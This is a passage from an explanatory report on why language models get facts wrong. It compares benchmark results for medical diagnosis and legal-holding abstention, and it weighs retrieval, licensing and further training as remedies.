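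RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of 4,306 cases from the hospitals that had supplied its training records, and in 71.9% of 283 cases from other hospitals. GPT-5 did so in 57.8% of those 283 cases. The gap was much smaller on RareBench, which lists patients' findings without the full record: RareSeek-R1 scored 39.2% and GPT-5 scored 35.3%.

The researchers also gave the same training to other general and medical models. The specialist texts raised accuracy by an average of 11.8% on cases from the same hospitals, 9.6% on those from other hospitals and 4.4% on RareBench. The reasoning examples added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9%. The gains were smallest on the cases least like the training records, so the models probably learned how to read hospital notes as well as facts about diseases. Those notes can include strong clues, such as genetic findings. RareSeek-R1's score fell from 68.4%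 to 19.2% when it had only a list of symptoms and signs extracted from the same notes.

These scores measure only how often a model ranked the right disease first, not whether it has become better at indicating when it lacks the information to answer. When tested on PhantomBench's invented terms, only one of three specialised models was more cautious than its general counterpart.

Training can make a model better at abstaining if the examples include cases where abstaining is right. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 passages from US court opinions. For some passages, the list of possible holdings did not include the correct one. One version learned from the right answers and another from the probabilities given by Jev, a decision model. The table gives results on new passages.

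| Version of Qwen3 8B | Correct | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

When none of the holdings was right, both trained versions chose a wrong one more often than the original model, which had answered "none" to most questions whether or not that was correct. Training made the probability assigned to "none" a better guide to whether that answer was correct. The AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.889 for the version trained on right answers. Expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023. A law firm could therefore set a stricter threshold and get more useful abstentions. However, the new passages came from the same dataset as the training passages, so the gain may not extend to an unfamiliar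 country's law.

Teaching a model to write "I don't know" is less reliable. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned open models on examples, some of which had that phrase in place of the answer. The tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

### Which remedy fits which gap

The right remedy depends on why the model gives the tenant the wrong notice period.

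| Cause of the error | Retrieval | Licence | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute was never in the corpus | Works if the collection holds it | Helps if a publisher has it | Can add it, but may also encourage guessing |
| It appeared too rarely to learn | Works from a single copy | Helps if free copies are hard to search | Works if the new text repeats it enough |
| The model learned an old version | Works if the search picks the version in force | Helps if the publisher keeps its text current | Needs repeating after each amendment |
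| The model learned it but can't recall it | Can supply the answer directly | Adds little | Can improve recall without new facts |

Retrieval addresses more causes of these gaps than licences or further training, and the developer doesn't have to know which cause applies. It works best for rare and recently changed rules, where one current document can replace thousands of repetitions in training. However, the model may rely on whatever the search returns, even when it is wrong.

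Further training makes most sense when the model lacks a skill, such as reading hospital notes or recognising that no listed authority fits. It can also help a model produce facts it has already stored, as chat training did for talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text. Training is a poor way to supply a notice period that a legislature may change next year, because the old number stays in the weights until someone retrains the model.

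If the island's statute exists only in print, none of the three remedies can work until someone scans it. One accurate scan, labelled with its date and place, would be enough for retrieval but probably not for training.
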